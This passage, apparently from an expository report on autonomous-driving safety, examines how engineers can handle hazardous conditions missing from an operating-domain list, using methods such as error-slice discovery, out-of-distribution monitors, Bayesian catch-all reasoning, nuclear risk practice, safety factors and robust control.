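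The experts examined 62 scenes that the program had flagged for missed vehicles. They saw no new condition in 29 and at least one candidate in the other 33. Traffic density and vehicle size came up most often, in 20 scenes each. Five scenes showed cars loaded on a trailer, and eight had incorrect labels.

The team then added some of the candidates to the network, recalculated the probabilities and counted the flagged scenes again.

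| Arrow added | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density → missed detection | −24.52% | Accepted |
| Traffic density → occlusion | −49.50% | Accepted |
| Traffic density → reflection | +7.82% | Rejected |
| Town or motorway → missed detection | −4.20% | Inconclusive |
| Vehicle parked, stopped or moving → missed detection | +29.02% | Rejected |

The result for towns was inconclusive because less than half a per cent of the data came from them. The team could not test cars on trailers because nobody had labelled them. The experts had noticed them only because they looked at the recorded scenes.

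The last row shows that adding a condition does not automatically reduce the number of flagged scenes, so the result for traffic density is evidence, but only that density helps to predict misses. Adee and colleagues warn that a third variable, still missing from the network, may control the effect. For example, dense traffic might throw up more spray, and the spray might hide vehicles from the lidar. An operating domain that excluded dense traffic would then still allow the car to follow a single lorry on a wet road, where spray could also hide vehicles.

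Adee (2023), in *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, shows how much a new condition can change an estimate. In one area near the car, the detector missed 79% of largely hidden vehicles. Traffic density affects both occlusion and misses, and when Adee removed its influence to isolate the effect of occlusion, the figure rose to 95%. Adee points out that with an acceptance limit of 80%, engineers using the first figure might have wrongly accepted the system.

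That limit is only an illustration. The first figure is still the right forecast if traffic stays as it was in the recordings, and the second matters when the mix of traffic changes. Engineers can make this correction only for variables they have recorded, so it does not protect against the third variable.

### Who names the shared feature?

The experts had to find the common features by eye. Error-slice discovery methods automate part of this work. An error slice is a group of inputs that share a recognisable feature and on which a model fails unusually often.

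*HiBug2* (2025) describes two approaches. Older programs group failures that a neural network represents similarly, and then a person or a captioning model describes each group. Newer programs tag the images with attributes first and then search for combinations of tags with many errors.

Grouping first could reveal a feature that has no name yet. But *HiBug2* cites studies in which such methods often struggled to produce coherent groups, and *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) notes that there is no proper measure of coherence without predefined labels. If a group contains a clown, a football mascot and a man carrying a mattress, someone still has to notice that all three have a bulky outline. Tagging first gives readable results but can find only features that are among the tags.

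*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses sentences instead of tags. A language model reads a description of the task and suggests conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle lying on the ground". The program derives further suggestions from descriptions of sample images. A second model that can interpret images scores how well each object fits each suggestion, and the program keeps the suggestions for which errors become more frequent as the score rises. For example, it kept dumpsters that look like trucks but rejected very distant cars, because the errors for those cars showed no consistent trend.

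To test the method, Zhang and colleagues studied the errors of several models on more than 12,000 photographs, including street scenes, and defined 21 slices for object detection. For each slice, they checked the ten objects that a program ranked as the best matches. On average, 73% of their own program's choices belonged to the slice, compared with 63% for HiBug2.

This benchmark cannot show whether a program finds features that the researchers missed. Zhang and colleagues replaced every error outside the named slices with the correct answer, which left no unnamed slices to discover. Suggestions based on the language model's general knowledge alone scored 62%, while those based on the images alone scored 21%. An unlisted condition is more likely to appear in the images, but the language model still chose which attributes the descriptions should cover. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that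 their suggestions may be incomplete and that rare failures may not appear in the data.

Naming a feature is still useful because engineers can then act on it. When Zhang and colleagues retrained a detector with extra weight on bicycles partly hidden by a person, its average precision for bicycles, a standard accuracy score, rose from 27.2 to 33.6. Ordinary retraining on bicycle images raised it only to 28.6.

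### Inputs unlike the training data

The methods so far need failures that someone has already identified. Out-of-distribution detection instead works while the car is driving and uses only the sensor input. One common method stores the list of numbers, called features, that a neural network computes for each training image. It then measures the distance from a new image's features to the fifth-nearest stored features and raises an alarm if this distance exceeds a threshold. Other methods use the network's own confidence, on the assumption that it will be low for unfamiliar inputs.

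These alarms do not follow the boundary of the operating domain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside its operating domain, while a rare European sign is inside the domain but may still be out of distribution because few training images contained it. An ODD monitor would not flag the European sign, but out-of-distribution detection might.

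Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested how well such alarms predict missed people. They used everyday photographs in which a standard detector found 64.3% of the people. Three out-of-distribution methods each rejected some of the images, with thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate. In the images they accepted, the detector found only slightly more of the people, between 65.1% and 65.5%, probably because most of the people it missed were in ordinary photographs rather than unusual ones.

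Zimmermann and colleagues therefore trained a monitor on examples of the detector's misses. In the images this monitor accepted, the detector found 84.5% of the people. Because rejected images don't count, a monitor can raise this figure by rejecting crowded scenes, which a car in a busy street could not avoid. In photographs with rain, snow or fog, the figure was 71.4%, compared with about 68% for the three older methods. On sketches, two of the older methods did better than the new monitor, so training on known misses does not help equally with every kind of unfamiliar image.

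Results from road data would be more relevant, but few suitable datasets exist. *2COOOL* (2025), which introduces a workshop on unlabelled driving hazards, cites a survey that found that even datasets with dozens of object categories lack diverse and rare examples.

#### False alarms and silent dangers

A bus with an unusual advertisement may look very different from the training images without affecting safety. If a car checked one image per second and 5% of ordinary images triggered an alarm, it would raise 180 false alarms an hour. To reduce this to one an hour, engineers would have to raise the alarm threshold until 99.97% of ordinary images passed, but many dangerous images would also pass.

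The opposite error occurs when a dangerous condition looks ordinary. Black ice can look like a damp road, and a junction can look normal when a lorry hides an officer who has just signalled "stop". No score can distinguish situations with the same sensor input, just as an ODD monitor cannot distinguish situations with the same attribute values.

A monitor can do better if it has a second source of information. Sun (2022), in *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, proposes comparing the lane markings and landmarks that the car perceives with those on a detailed map. The monitor can detect a mismatch without having an attribute for its cause, which could be worn paint, an outdated map or a condition nobody has listed. The comparison would miss black ice, however, because ice of this kind changes neither the markings nor the map.

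### When can a program learn to recognise novelty?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend a 2022 conference paper on what such methods can achieve in principle. A program sees only ordinary examples during training and must later separate ordinary inputs from new ones. In the simplest version, its risk is

R = (1 − α) × (share of ordinary inputs flagged) + α × (share of new inputs accepted),

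where α is the proportion of inputs that are new. Suppose that α is 1%, and the program flags 5% of ordinary inputs and accepts 40% of new ones. Its risk is 0.0535. A program that never raises an alarm has a risk of only 0.01, although it is useless. Fang and colleagues mostly require the program to do well for every α, since nobody knows the true value, and this rules out such a program.

They call the task learnable if the program's risk approaches the lowest achievable risk as the number of ordinary examples grows, whichever permitted kind of new input it later receives. They prove that the task is not learnable in general if new and ordinary inputs can overlap. Under some conditions, it is not learnable even if the inputs never overlap.

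In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) strengthen the second result and show what would make the task possible. Suppose each input is a single number and the ordinary examples lie between 0 and 1. However many examples there are, gaps remain between them, and new inputs could lie in any gap. But if every new input is more than 0.1 away from every possible ordinary one, the program can accept anything within 0.1 of an example and flag the rest. It will never accept a new input, and with enough examples it will rarely flag an ordinary one.

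Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that methods may work in practice because real data often have such helpful properties. This is plausible for a photograph of a flood among photographs of dry roads. For an operating domain, though, relying on a minimum distance from the training data means making an assumption about conditions nobody has listed. A mascot costume may look very different from anything in the training images, but a long coat that hides the wearer's legs may confuse the detector even though it looks much like other coats. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one method to work everywhere.

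### Checking the claims themselves

A company can also monitor whether its safety claims still hold, without trying to recognise unusual conditions. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, uses safety performance indicators for this purpose. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), each indicator compares a measured quantity with a threshold and is tied to a specific claim in the safety argument. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt, whatever the cause.

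Suppose a company claims that its cars detect a pedestrian late and brake hard at most once every 10,000 miles. Over 200,000 miles, it should see no more than about 20 such events. If it records 38, the claim is almost certainly false, because a rate of one per 10,000 miles would produce at least that many only about 0.02% of the time. The count could rise during carnival even though Spec(x) stayed true. Engineers would know something was wrong before anyone had thought of costumes, and could group the events by date and place to look for the cause.

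Hard braking is a leading indicator because it can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt, whereas crashes are a lagging indicator. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) gives the example of an aircraft that taxis by itself and could run off the side of the runway. The aircraft would first stray from the centreline, so an operator could count these deviations without knowing whether wind, ice or a software fault had caused them.

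An indicator can test only a claim that somebody has made. If Waymo had claimed that remote staff would answer every request within 30 seconds, the backlog during the San Francisco power cut would have shown the claim to be false. Without a claim about waiting times, there would have been nothing to compare with a threshold. A count of late detections also leaves out pedestrians whom the car never detected.

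UL 4600 strongly recommends comparing predictions from leading indicators with later results from lagging indicators. If hard braking remains rare while collisions with pedestrians increase, the cars may be hitting people without braking for them.

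## Can a probability be given to conditions nobody has thought of?

Novelty alarms and safety indicators respond to a condition only after a vehicle has met it. Before release, a company would like to know the probability that its list of operating conditions omits nothing dangerous. Bayesian reasoning, which seems the natural way to calculate this, requires a probability for the catch-all hypothesis that none of the listed possibilities is true.

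### Why the list of hypotheses needs a last entry

The probabilities of competing hypotheses must add up to 1, which makes sense only if the hypotheses cover every possibility. The statistician George Barnard objected to this requirement in a discussion published in 1962 and reposted as *The “catch-all” factor* (Barnard, 2015). He argued that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain a set of data.

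In the nineteenth century, physicists debated whether light consists of waves or particles. They could not be sure that either theory was right, so a complete set of hypotheses also needed a third, that both were false. Salmon (1990), in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, credits the philosopher Abner Shimony with naming this third hypothesis the "catchall".

For a list of operating conditions, let C be the hypothesis that the list has no dangerous omission, and let E be a test record. Bayes's theorem gives the probability of C after the test:

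P(C | E) = P(C) × P(E | C) / [P(C) × P(E | C) + P(not C) × P(E | not C)].

P(C) is the prior probability, before the test, that the list is complete. P(E | C) and P(E | not C) are likelihoods, the probabilities of the record if the list is complete and if it is incomplete. Engineers can estimate how many failures fog would cause because they know what fog does to a camera. They can't make such an estimate for "something we haven't listed", so P(E | not C) has no definite value.

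In science, the catch-all hypothesis combines all the theories that nobody takes seriously with all those that nobody has thought of yet. Salmon calls its likelihood, or how well it would predict the evidence, "totally intractable", because a scientist would have to guess the future history of science to estimate it.

### A hundred thousand clean kilometres

Suppose engineers are 90% confident that their list is complete. They assume that an omitted condition, if there is one, would cause a failure once every million kilometres on average. For simplicity, suppose also that listed conditions never cause failures. The test fleet then drives 100,000 kilometres without a failure.

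If the list is complete, a clean record was certain. If it is incomplete, the chance of a clean record was e^(−0.1), or about 0.905. The probability that the list is complete is therefore

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.905) = 0.909.

The test raised the engineers' confidence by less than one percentage point, because a fleet with a gap in its list would probably have had a clean record too. The table shows the same calculation for other failure rates and distances.

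| Average distance between failures if a condition is missing | After 100,000 clean km | After 1 million | After 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 km | over 0.9999 | over 0.9999 | over 0.9999 |
| 100,000 km | 0.961 | over 0.9999 | over 0.9999 |
| 1 million km | 0.909 | 0.961 | over 0.9999 |
| 100 million km | 0.900 | 0.901 | 0.909 |

The engineers would need about 2.4 million clean kilometres to become 99% confident if the omitted condition caused a failure once every million kilometres, but 240 million if it caused one every 100 million. They cannot tell which distance applies, because they don't know the failure rate of a condition nobody has identified.

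The engineers could assign weights to several possible failure rates, but they would have to choose those weights. Suppose they consider only two rates, one failure every 10,000 kilometres and one every 100 million. With equal weights, the probability that the list is complete, given 100,000 clean kilometres, is 0.947. If they give the higher rate a weight of 90%, the probability is 0.989, and if they give it 10%, it is 0.909. Whatever the rate, a clean record cannot make completeness less probable, so the result always lies between 0.9, the prior the engineers assumed, and 1.

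If the condition that may be missing from the list is carnival costumes, and the fleet drove only in weeks without a carnival, the probability that the list is complete stays at exactly 0.9, however many kilometres the fleet drove without incident.

A failure has a much larger effect. Suppose that listed conditions cause a failure once every 100 million kilometres and an omitted condition would add one every million. If engineers are 99% sure that their list is complete, a single failure in 100,000 kilometres of fleet driving raises the probability of an omission from 1% to about 48%, even before anyone investigates the cause. Engineers who had dropped the 1% from the calculation would miss this change. Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore*, criticise leaving out very improbable alternatives in this way.

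### Shimony, Salmon and Earman

Shimony recommended a fairly high prior for the catch-all. His reason, as Salmon reports it, was that experience shows both that serious scientists' hypotheses have some chance of success and that science is difficult and frustrating. Shimony gave no number and, according to Wenmackers and Romeijn's *New Theory about Old Evidence* (2016), suggested that nobody should. His advice is sensible for keeping an open mind, but it does not help calculate the probability that a list is complete.

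Salmon avoids the catch-all by comparing two named theories, T₁ and T₂:

P(T₁ | E) / P(T₂ | E) = [P(T₁) / P(T₂)] × [P(E | T₁) / P(E | T₂)].

The formula for each theory's probability includes the catch-all, the possibility that the cause was a condition nobody listed, but this term cancels when one theory's probability is divided by the other's. Suppose a car fails to detect a pedestrian, and investigators suspect either fog or low sun. Before seeing the camera images, they consider fog three times as probable as low sun, but the images are six times as likely under low sun as under fog. Low sun is then twice as probable as fog, even if the real cause was neither, such as a costume the pedestrian was wearing.

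A ratio is enough for a scientist choosing between two theories, but it does not help a company that claims its list is complete, because the company is claiming that the catch-all is false.

One of Salmon's historical examples suggests when the catch-all deserves more weight. In 1831 the physicist David Brewster drew attention to dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight that has passed through certain gases. A gas can block one exact wavelength and let through others that are almost the same. Neither the wave theory nor the particle theory of light could explain this, and such lines later played a major part in overthrowing classical physics. Likewise, a failure that fits no listed condition is a reason to suspect that the list omits something, although it doesn't show how probable an omission is.

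The philosopher John Earman, whose account Wenmackers and Romeijn summarise, treated the catch-all as a store of probability for future theories. Scientists "shave off" part of it for each new theory and leave the older theories' probabilities unchanged. Earman was dissatisfied with this, partly because later theories would receive smaller and smaller shares.

Suppose engineers give a 10% probability to the hypothesis that the next failure will have an unlisted cause. Each time they discover a new cause, they transfer half of the remaining probability to it. After ten discoveries, only about 0.01% is left for unlisted causes. The team would then be almost certain that it would not be surprised again, although ten surprises should make it suspect that its search was poor.

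### What past omissions suggest about the next one

Salmon proposes that a prior should estimate how often hypotheses of the same kind have succeeded. For the catch-all, the best-known argument from history is in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) by the philosopher Kyle Stanford. Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out its rivals, which is reliable only if the right theory was among those they considered. Stanford argues that it frequently was not, since scientists repeatedly failed to conceive of theories that fitted their evidence and that later scientists accepted. He calls these theories unconceived alternatives.

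Much of Stanford's evidence comes from nineteenth-century theories of inheritance. Darwin proposed that all parts of the body shed tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive cells. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material. Stanford concludes that today's scientists are probably also overlooking alternatives, at least to their most fundamental theories.

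Critics object that there are far more scientists now than in Darwin's day, with better instruments and more colleagues to point out what they have missed. Stanford has replied that professional careers, peer review and large research grants also make scientists more cautious, so they may explore fewer radical alternatives than before. Whether this caution outweighs the larger number of researchers is an empirical question that historical examples alone cannot settle.

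Other critics argue that track records differ between fields, so failures in one are weak evidence about another. Stanford partly agrees. He aims his argument at claims that rest mainly on eliminating rival theories, not at everything scientists believe.

A new theory usually replaces an old one, but discovering a new hazard leaves the rest of a hazard list intact. Fog, for example, remains dangerous after engineers learn that costumes are a hazard too. A single discovery is still enough to refute the claim that the list was complete. The threat from missing conditions is also easier to limit, because an omission matters only as much as the harm it causes. An incomplete list can still be good enough if the missing conditions are rare and mild.

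The field-by-field objection helps engineers choose which record to examine. They could collect old lists of operating conditions for similar vehicles and count how many later needed a new attribute. If all ten such lists did, Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, would put the probability that the eleventh list is complete at 1/12, or about 8%. After the 100,000 clean kilometres in the earlier example, that probability would be about 9% instead of 91%.

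The ten lists are invented, and a real record would not include omissions that had not yet caused an accident. But even a rough record would be a better basis for a prior than the confidence of the team that wrote the list, since the fault-tree experiments showed how easily people overlook missing branches.

### Evidence from a fruitless search

When a long search turns up nothing new, people often take this as a sign that little is left to find. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) examine this reasoning for scientific theories that are hard to test directly, such as string theory. They ask whether the failure to find an alternative can count as evidence for the existing theory.

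Their argument depends on the number of possible alternatives to the existing theory, which nobody knows. If there are few, scientists are more likely to search without finding one, and the theory is more likely to fit all past and future observations. A fruitless search therefore makes a small number of alternatives more probable, which makes the theory more probable.

Dawid and colleagues prove that this holds under a few assumptions, including that the reasoner is not already certain that the number of alternatives is infinite, and that the number of alternatives is independent of how hard the problem is. Herzberg (2014) discusses the independence assumption and proves a more general version of the theorem in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*.

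A fruitless search may instead mean that the problem was too hard for the people searching. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that the failed search could support this explanation more strongly than it supports the theory.

The same problem arises when a review team looks for missing conditions. Suppose the list has a 50% chance of being complete, and the team has a 50% chance of being well suited to the task. If the list has an omission, a suitable team would find it 80% of the time and an unsuitable team 5% of the time. If the team finds nothing, the probability that the list is complete rises from 50% to 63%, but the probability that the team was unsuitable rises almost as much, to 62%.

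Engineers can distinguish these possibilities by testing the team. The same fruitless search would raise the probability that the list is complete to 83% if they knew the team was suitable, but the probability would be only 51% if they knew it was unsuitable. A company could delete ten known conditions from a copy of the list and count how many the team restores. This would measure how well the team finds conditions that somebody already knows, but the team might do much worse with conditions that nobody has named.

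Philosophers disagree about how much the no-alternatives argument achieves. Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects that it can persuade only people who already accept that theories can gain support without direct tests. Tushar Menon argues that it gives a theory significant support only if the prior probabilities for the number of alternatives are tuned implausibly. Dawid replies in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that these priors are plausible in a successful research field.

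That reply also limits how much carries over to operating domains. If experts in a field have usually found the important conditions, engineers have some reason to trust a search that finds no new ones. A new kind of vehicle in a new city has no such history, so its engineers would have to assume that their search had found the important conditions, which is what they want to demonstrate.

### When a new possibility appears

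Economists and philosophers have also studied what people should believe after they learn of a possibility they had never considered. They call this kind of learning "growing awareness". Ordinary Bayesian updating cannot represent it, because updating only redistributes probability among a fixed set of possibilities.

#### Keeping the old ratios

Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, model how beliefs change as a decision maker's set of possibilities expands. Under reverse Bayesianism, when a new possibility is given some probability, the probabilities of the old ones shrink by the same factor, so the ratios between them stay the same.

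Suppose engineers attribute missed pedestrians to fog with a probability of 60%, to low sun with 20% and to a dirty lens with 20%. They then learn that costumes are another possible cause. If they give costumes 20%, the others fall to 48%, 16% and 16%. If they give costumes 50%, the others fall to 30%, 10% and 10%. Both results obey the rule because they preserve the original ratios, with fog still three times as probable as low sun. *Operationalizing Reverse Bayesianism* points out that reverse Bayesianism alone therefore does not fully determine the new probabilities.

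Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), argue that even the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities should sometimes change, because a new possibility can affect how well the old ones explain the evidence. Suppose missed detections increase in the week after a software release, and engineers judge the release four times as likely to be faulty as sound. Someone then points out that it was carnival week and that costumes could have caused the increase. Costumes would explain how a sound release could produce these results, so the ratio should no longer be four to one.

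This is a serious limitation for safety work, where a newly discovered hazard is often interesting because it offers another explanation for old failures. Reverse Bayesianism remains reasonable when the new possibility does not affect the comparison between the old ones. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later generalised it so that a discovery can also rule out states the decision maker had thought possible.

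#### Expecting surprises

The 2013 model does not include unlisted possibilities until somebody discovers them. The decision maker behaves as if the current set were complete, even after many surprises. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, therefore add an outcome that means "none of the above".

In their example, a patient chooses between two medicines. Each may succeed, fail or have a side effect that nobody has foreseen, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of outcomes. The older model would include only the four in which neither medicine has an unforeseen side effect.

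The patient can now assign a probability to the other five combinations and a value to the unknown outcome. That value may be low if surprises frighten her or high if they excite her. Karni and Vierø infer the probability and the value from the choices she would make. They allow only bets that somebody could settle afterwards, such as a promise to deliver any new outcome that turns up.

The probability of further surprises may fall, rise or stay the same after a discovery, unlike under Earman's shaving off. It can fall when explorers map one of the last unknown regions of the Earth, and rise when a scientific discovery raises new questions. This flexibility suits hazard lists much better than shaving off does, because an engineer may well expect an eleventh surprise after finding the tenth.

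However, a probability inferred from choices reflects only what a person believes. An engineer might act as if there were a 1% chance of an unlisted hazard, and a more cautious colleague as if there were a 20% chance. Both could satisfy the model's requirements, and the model would offer no way to tell which of them was better informed.

#### Leaving the catch-all open

Wenmackers and Romeijn's open-minded Bayesianism includes a catch-all hypothesis but gives it neither a definite prior nor a definite likelihood. In the "vocal" version, an unknown quantity stands for the catch-all's prior and appears in every result. In the "silent" version, reasoners leave the catch-all out and state each probability on the condition that the truth is among the listed hypotheses.

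They illustrate this with a food inspector who tests dishes for *Salmonella*. She assumes that a clean kitchen infects 1% of its dishes and an unclean one 20%. All five dishes she orders test positive. For a clean kitchen, the probability of this result is 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion. For an unclean one, it is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If she thought the two equally probable beforehand, an unclean kitchen is now 3.2 million times as probable as a clean one.

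But five positive results would be surprising even in an unclean kitchen. The inspector wonders whether her test strips are contaminated, which would make every dish test positive. If she gives this explanation the same prior as the other two, it becomes 3,125 times as probable as an unclean kitchen. She doesn't need to test more dishes, because the results she already has support the new explanation.

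Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend the silent version for ordinary work and the vocal version when somebody proposes a new hypothesis. Because the catch-all has no definite probability, repeated discoveries cannot use it up, which answers Earman's worry. But this also makes every conclusion conditional. The inspector can say that contaminated strips are the best of her three explanations, but not how probable it is that one of the three is correct.

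This is relative completeness again, expressed in probabilities. The example still shows that engineers should look for another hypothesis when the evidence is very improbable under every listed one. They can do this without knowing the probability of the catch-all.

Open-minded Bayesianism can also lose a guarantee of standard Bayesian reasoning, which is that the reasoner's predictions eventually agree with the true hypothesis if it is on the list from the start. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's version does not preserve this guarantee, and proposes one that does. The danger is that people can keep inventing false hypotheses that fit past data perfectly. An analyst could keep explaining each accident with a new condition made to fit it, without ever predicting the next accident.

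The table shows what engineers could claim under each approach before and after they learn about costumes.

| Approach | Before anyone thinks of costumes | After someone does |
|---|---|---|
| Karni and Vierø, 2013 | The listed causes are the only ones | The old causes keep their ratios, and the engineers choose a share for costumes |
| Karni and Vierø, 2014 | An unlisted outcome has a probability that reflects the engineers' own beliefs | Further surprises may seem more or less likely than before |
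| Wenmackers and Romeijn | If the cause is on the list, fog is three times as probable as low sun | The engineers give costumes a prior and compare all the causes using the old evidence |

None of these approaches gives engineers an objective probability that their list is complete. The 2014 model comes closest because it at least has a place for that probability.

### How nuclear risk analysts treat what they left out

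Nuclear engineers faced this problem publicly in the 1970s. The Reactor Safety Study, directed by Norman Rasmussen and published in 1975, estimated the risk of reactor accidents in the United States. Its analysts used event trees, which follow the possible consequences of an initial fault, and fault trees. They added up the probabilities of the accident sequences they had identified, so any sequence they had missed contributed nothing to the total.

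In 1978 a review group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis reported on the study to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The group supported the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty of its results. The group could not determine whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low. It also held that analysts cannot prove that event trees and fault trees include everything, and should instead aim to show, with reasonable assurance, that whatever they omitted adds little to the risk.

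This is a more useful goal than a complete list because it allows harmless omissions. It is still difficult to meet for hazards that nobody has identified, because an analyst cannot calculate how much risk they add.

The NRC's later guidance, NUREG-1855 (2009), distinguishes three sources of uncertainty in a risk analysis. Parameter uncertainty is about numbers, such as how often a pump fails. Model uncertainty is about how to represent something, such as how operators behave in an emergency. Completeness uncertainty is about risks that the analysis leaves out.

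Some of these omissions are deliberate, as when an analysis excludes earthquakes or accidents that start while the reactor is shut down. Analysts can often show that the excluded events add a negligible amount to the risk, or calculate an upper limit on how much they add. If an earthquake severe enough to damage the plant happens at most once in 100,000 years, earthquakes cannot cause core damage more often than that.

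Nobody can calculate a probability for a hazard that nobody knows about. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission relies on safety margins and several independent layers of protection against such hazards, and does not ask analysts to invent a probability for them. In Bayesian terms, it assigns no probability to the catch-all hypothesis, which covers every possibility not listed, and tries to limit the harm if that hypothesis turns out to be true.

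### Epistemic accidents

The sociologist John Downer argues that some accidents will happen however carefully engineers work. In *737-Cabriolet* (2011), he defines an epistemic accident as one caused by an engineering assumption that was wrong, although people had good reasons to believe it at the time. Tests and models can never reproduce every feature of real use, so a few well-supported assumptions will turn out to be false. He expects such accidents to be more common in innovative designs, where engineers have less experience.

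His main example is an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that lost a large section of its roof in flight over Hawaii in 1988. A flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the plane. The designers had expected reinforcing strips to contain any tear in the fuselage and let the air escape through a limited opening. But in this old aircraft, many small cracks had formed along a row of rivets and joined up, and the tear spread much further.

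Downer's argument explains why a conscientious company can still have an incomplete list, but the Aloha accident was more avoidable than his account suggests. The NTSB found that the airline's maintenance programme failed to detect significant damage. Boeing had already warned operators about these joints, and the aviation regulator had required inspections of only some of them.

Downer could reply that warnings always look clearer after an accident, and that his definition depends on what people could reasonably believe beforehand. This is a fair point about the designers, who had tests to support their assumption. It is less convincing for the airline, since inspectors could have found the cracks and grounded the aircraft without knowing how far the roof would tear.

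## Which safety measures work without a list of conditions?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety margins and layers of protection limit harm even when nobody knows what will cause it. The encyclopedia article *Safety Engineering* describes many engineering measures as ways to reduce the damage from unknown sources of failure. Driving slowly, for example, reduces the damage from a collision whether fog, a carnival costume or a software fault caused it.

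*Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) collects 24 principles and sorts them into inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe failure and procedural safeguards. It explains them using a distinction from decision theory between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they don't. According to *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006), uncertainty also covers outcomes that nobody has foreseen, so attributes omitted from the list count as uncertainty.

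Each of these measures replaces the list of conditions with an assumption about something else, such as how far a car's braking can deteriorate. A condition nobody thought of can still make that assumption false.

### Safety factors

A safety factor is the ratio between the largest load a structure can bear and the load it will carry in use. A bridge with a factor of 2 can bear twice the maximum load it will carry in use. Hansson lists five things that engineers expect the factor to cover: higher loads than foreseen, weaker materials, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error.

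Engineers could in principle use probabilities for variable loads and materials, but test data rarely show how often extreme values occur. Suppose a material has an average strength of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Two common statistical curves, the gamma and the lognormal, both put about 26% of samples below 90. But the gamma puts about 1 in 47,000 below 50, while the lognormal puts about 1 in 410,000 there. A few hundred tests could not show which curve is right.

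The same idea works for braking. The robot vehicle SPIDER, travelling at 50 km/h, starts braking 40.1 metres from an obstacle. With a factor of 1.5, it would start at 60.2 metres and stop in time as long as its deceleration was at least 2.1 m/s². Rain that cut its deceleration to 3 m/s² would no longer cause a collision, and neither would worn tyres or wet leaves with the same effect, even if nobody had listed them as conditions.

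The longer distance does not help if the lidars never detect the obstacle. A safety factor protects against an unlisted condition only if the condition affects the quantity that has the margin, and by less than the margin. London's Millennium Bridge swayed sideways under a crowd, which extra strength against the crowd's weight does not by itself prevent. Doubling the damping would have doubled the number of people the bridge could take, but the design code gave engineers no reason to add a margin for damping.

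Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that engineers need both probabilistic analysis and safety factors. Probabilistic analysis helps them set priorities and compare safety measures, while safety factors deal with dangers that can't be given a meaningful probability. The textbook chapter *System Reliability* gives a reason not to rely on calculated probabilities alone: they are much lower than the failure rates seen in practice, because the calculations leave out gross errors in design, construction and use.

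Thorburn and MacArthur also consider gross error the greatest danger to the public, but they argue that too much emphasis on safety factors hides this danger. They have a point about large mistakes, because a factor of 2 protects against an engineer who underestimates a load by 40% but not against one who misplaces a decimal point.

### Limiting the energy

Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of containing it. Hansson's examples include using fireproof materials in place of flammable ones and running a chemical reaction at low temperature and pressure. A car cannot do without kinetic energy, but it can carry less of it. The energy is ½mv², where m is the car's mass and v its speed, so cutting the impact speed from 50 to 30 km/h removes

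1 − (30/50)² = 64%

of the energy. This holds even if the car never brakes because its detector missed the pedestrian entirely.

If the detector does work, driving more slowly helps even more. Suppose two cars detect a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, take one second to react and then brake at 5 m/s². The car travelling at 30 km/h stops after 15.3 metres, while the one travelling at 50 km/h hits the pedestrian at about 41 km/h.

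A speed limit is meant to reduce harm from the energy of the car's own movement. But the Cruise taxi was moving slowly when it dragged a pedestrian, and a slow car on a motorway can still be hit by a fast lorry. A 50 kg delivery robot at 6 km/h has a thousandth of the kinetic energy of a two-tonne car at 30 km/h, so it is unlikely to kill anyone by running into them. However, one such robot got in the way of a fire engine in 2025, according to the incident list in *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026).

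### Disturbances up to a stated size

A controller is the part of the software that turns measurements into steering or braking commands. In robust control, engineers design it to keep the car within set limits for every disturbance up to a stated size, whatever the source.

Let e be a car's distance from the centre of its lane, in metres. At each step the controller corrects half of this deviation, while a disturbance w moves the car by up to 0.1 metres either way. The next deviation is then

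e − 0.5e + w = 0.5e + w.

If the car is 0.2 metres off centre, the controller halves that to 0.1 and the disturbance can add at most 0.1. A car that starts in the centre therefore never strays more than 0.2 metres from it. The proof holds whether wind, a rut or a soft tyre pushes the car sideways.

However, it also relies on a model of how the car responds to steering. Suppose a steering command has only a fifth of its normal effect on ice. The controller corrects a tenth of the deviation at each step instead of half, and the limit rises from 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 metres to 0.1/0.1 = 1 metre, which could put the car in the next lane. Engineers can design for a range of responses, such as 80% to 120% of normal, but they have to choose a range wide enough to include ice.

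The controller also needs a correct measurement of e. At roadworks where the old markings are still visible, it could measure e from those markings and keep the car centred in a closed lane.

### A simple controller in reserve

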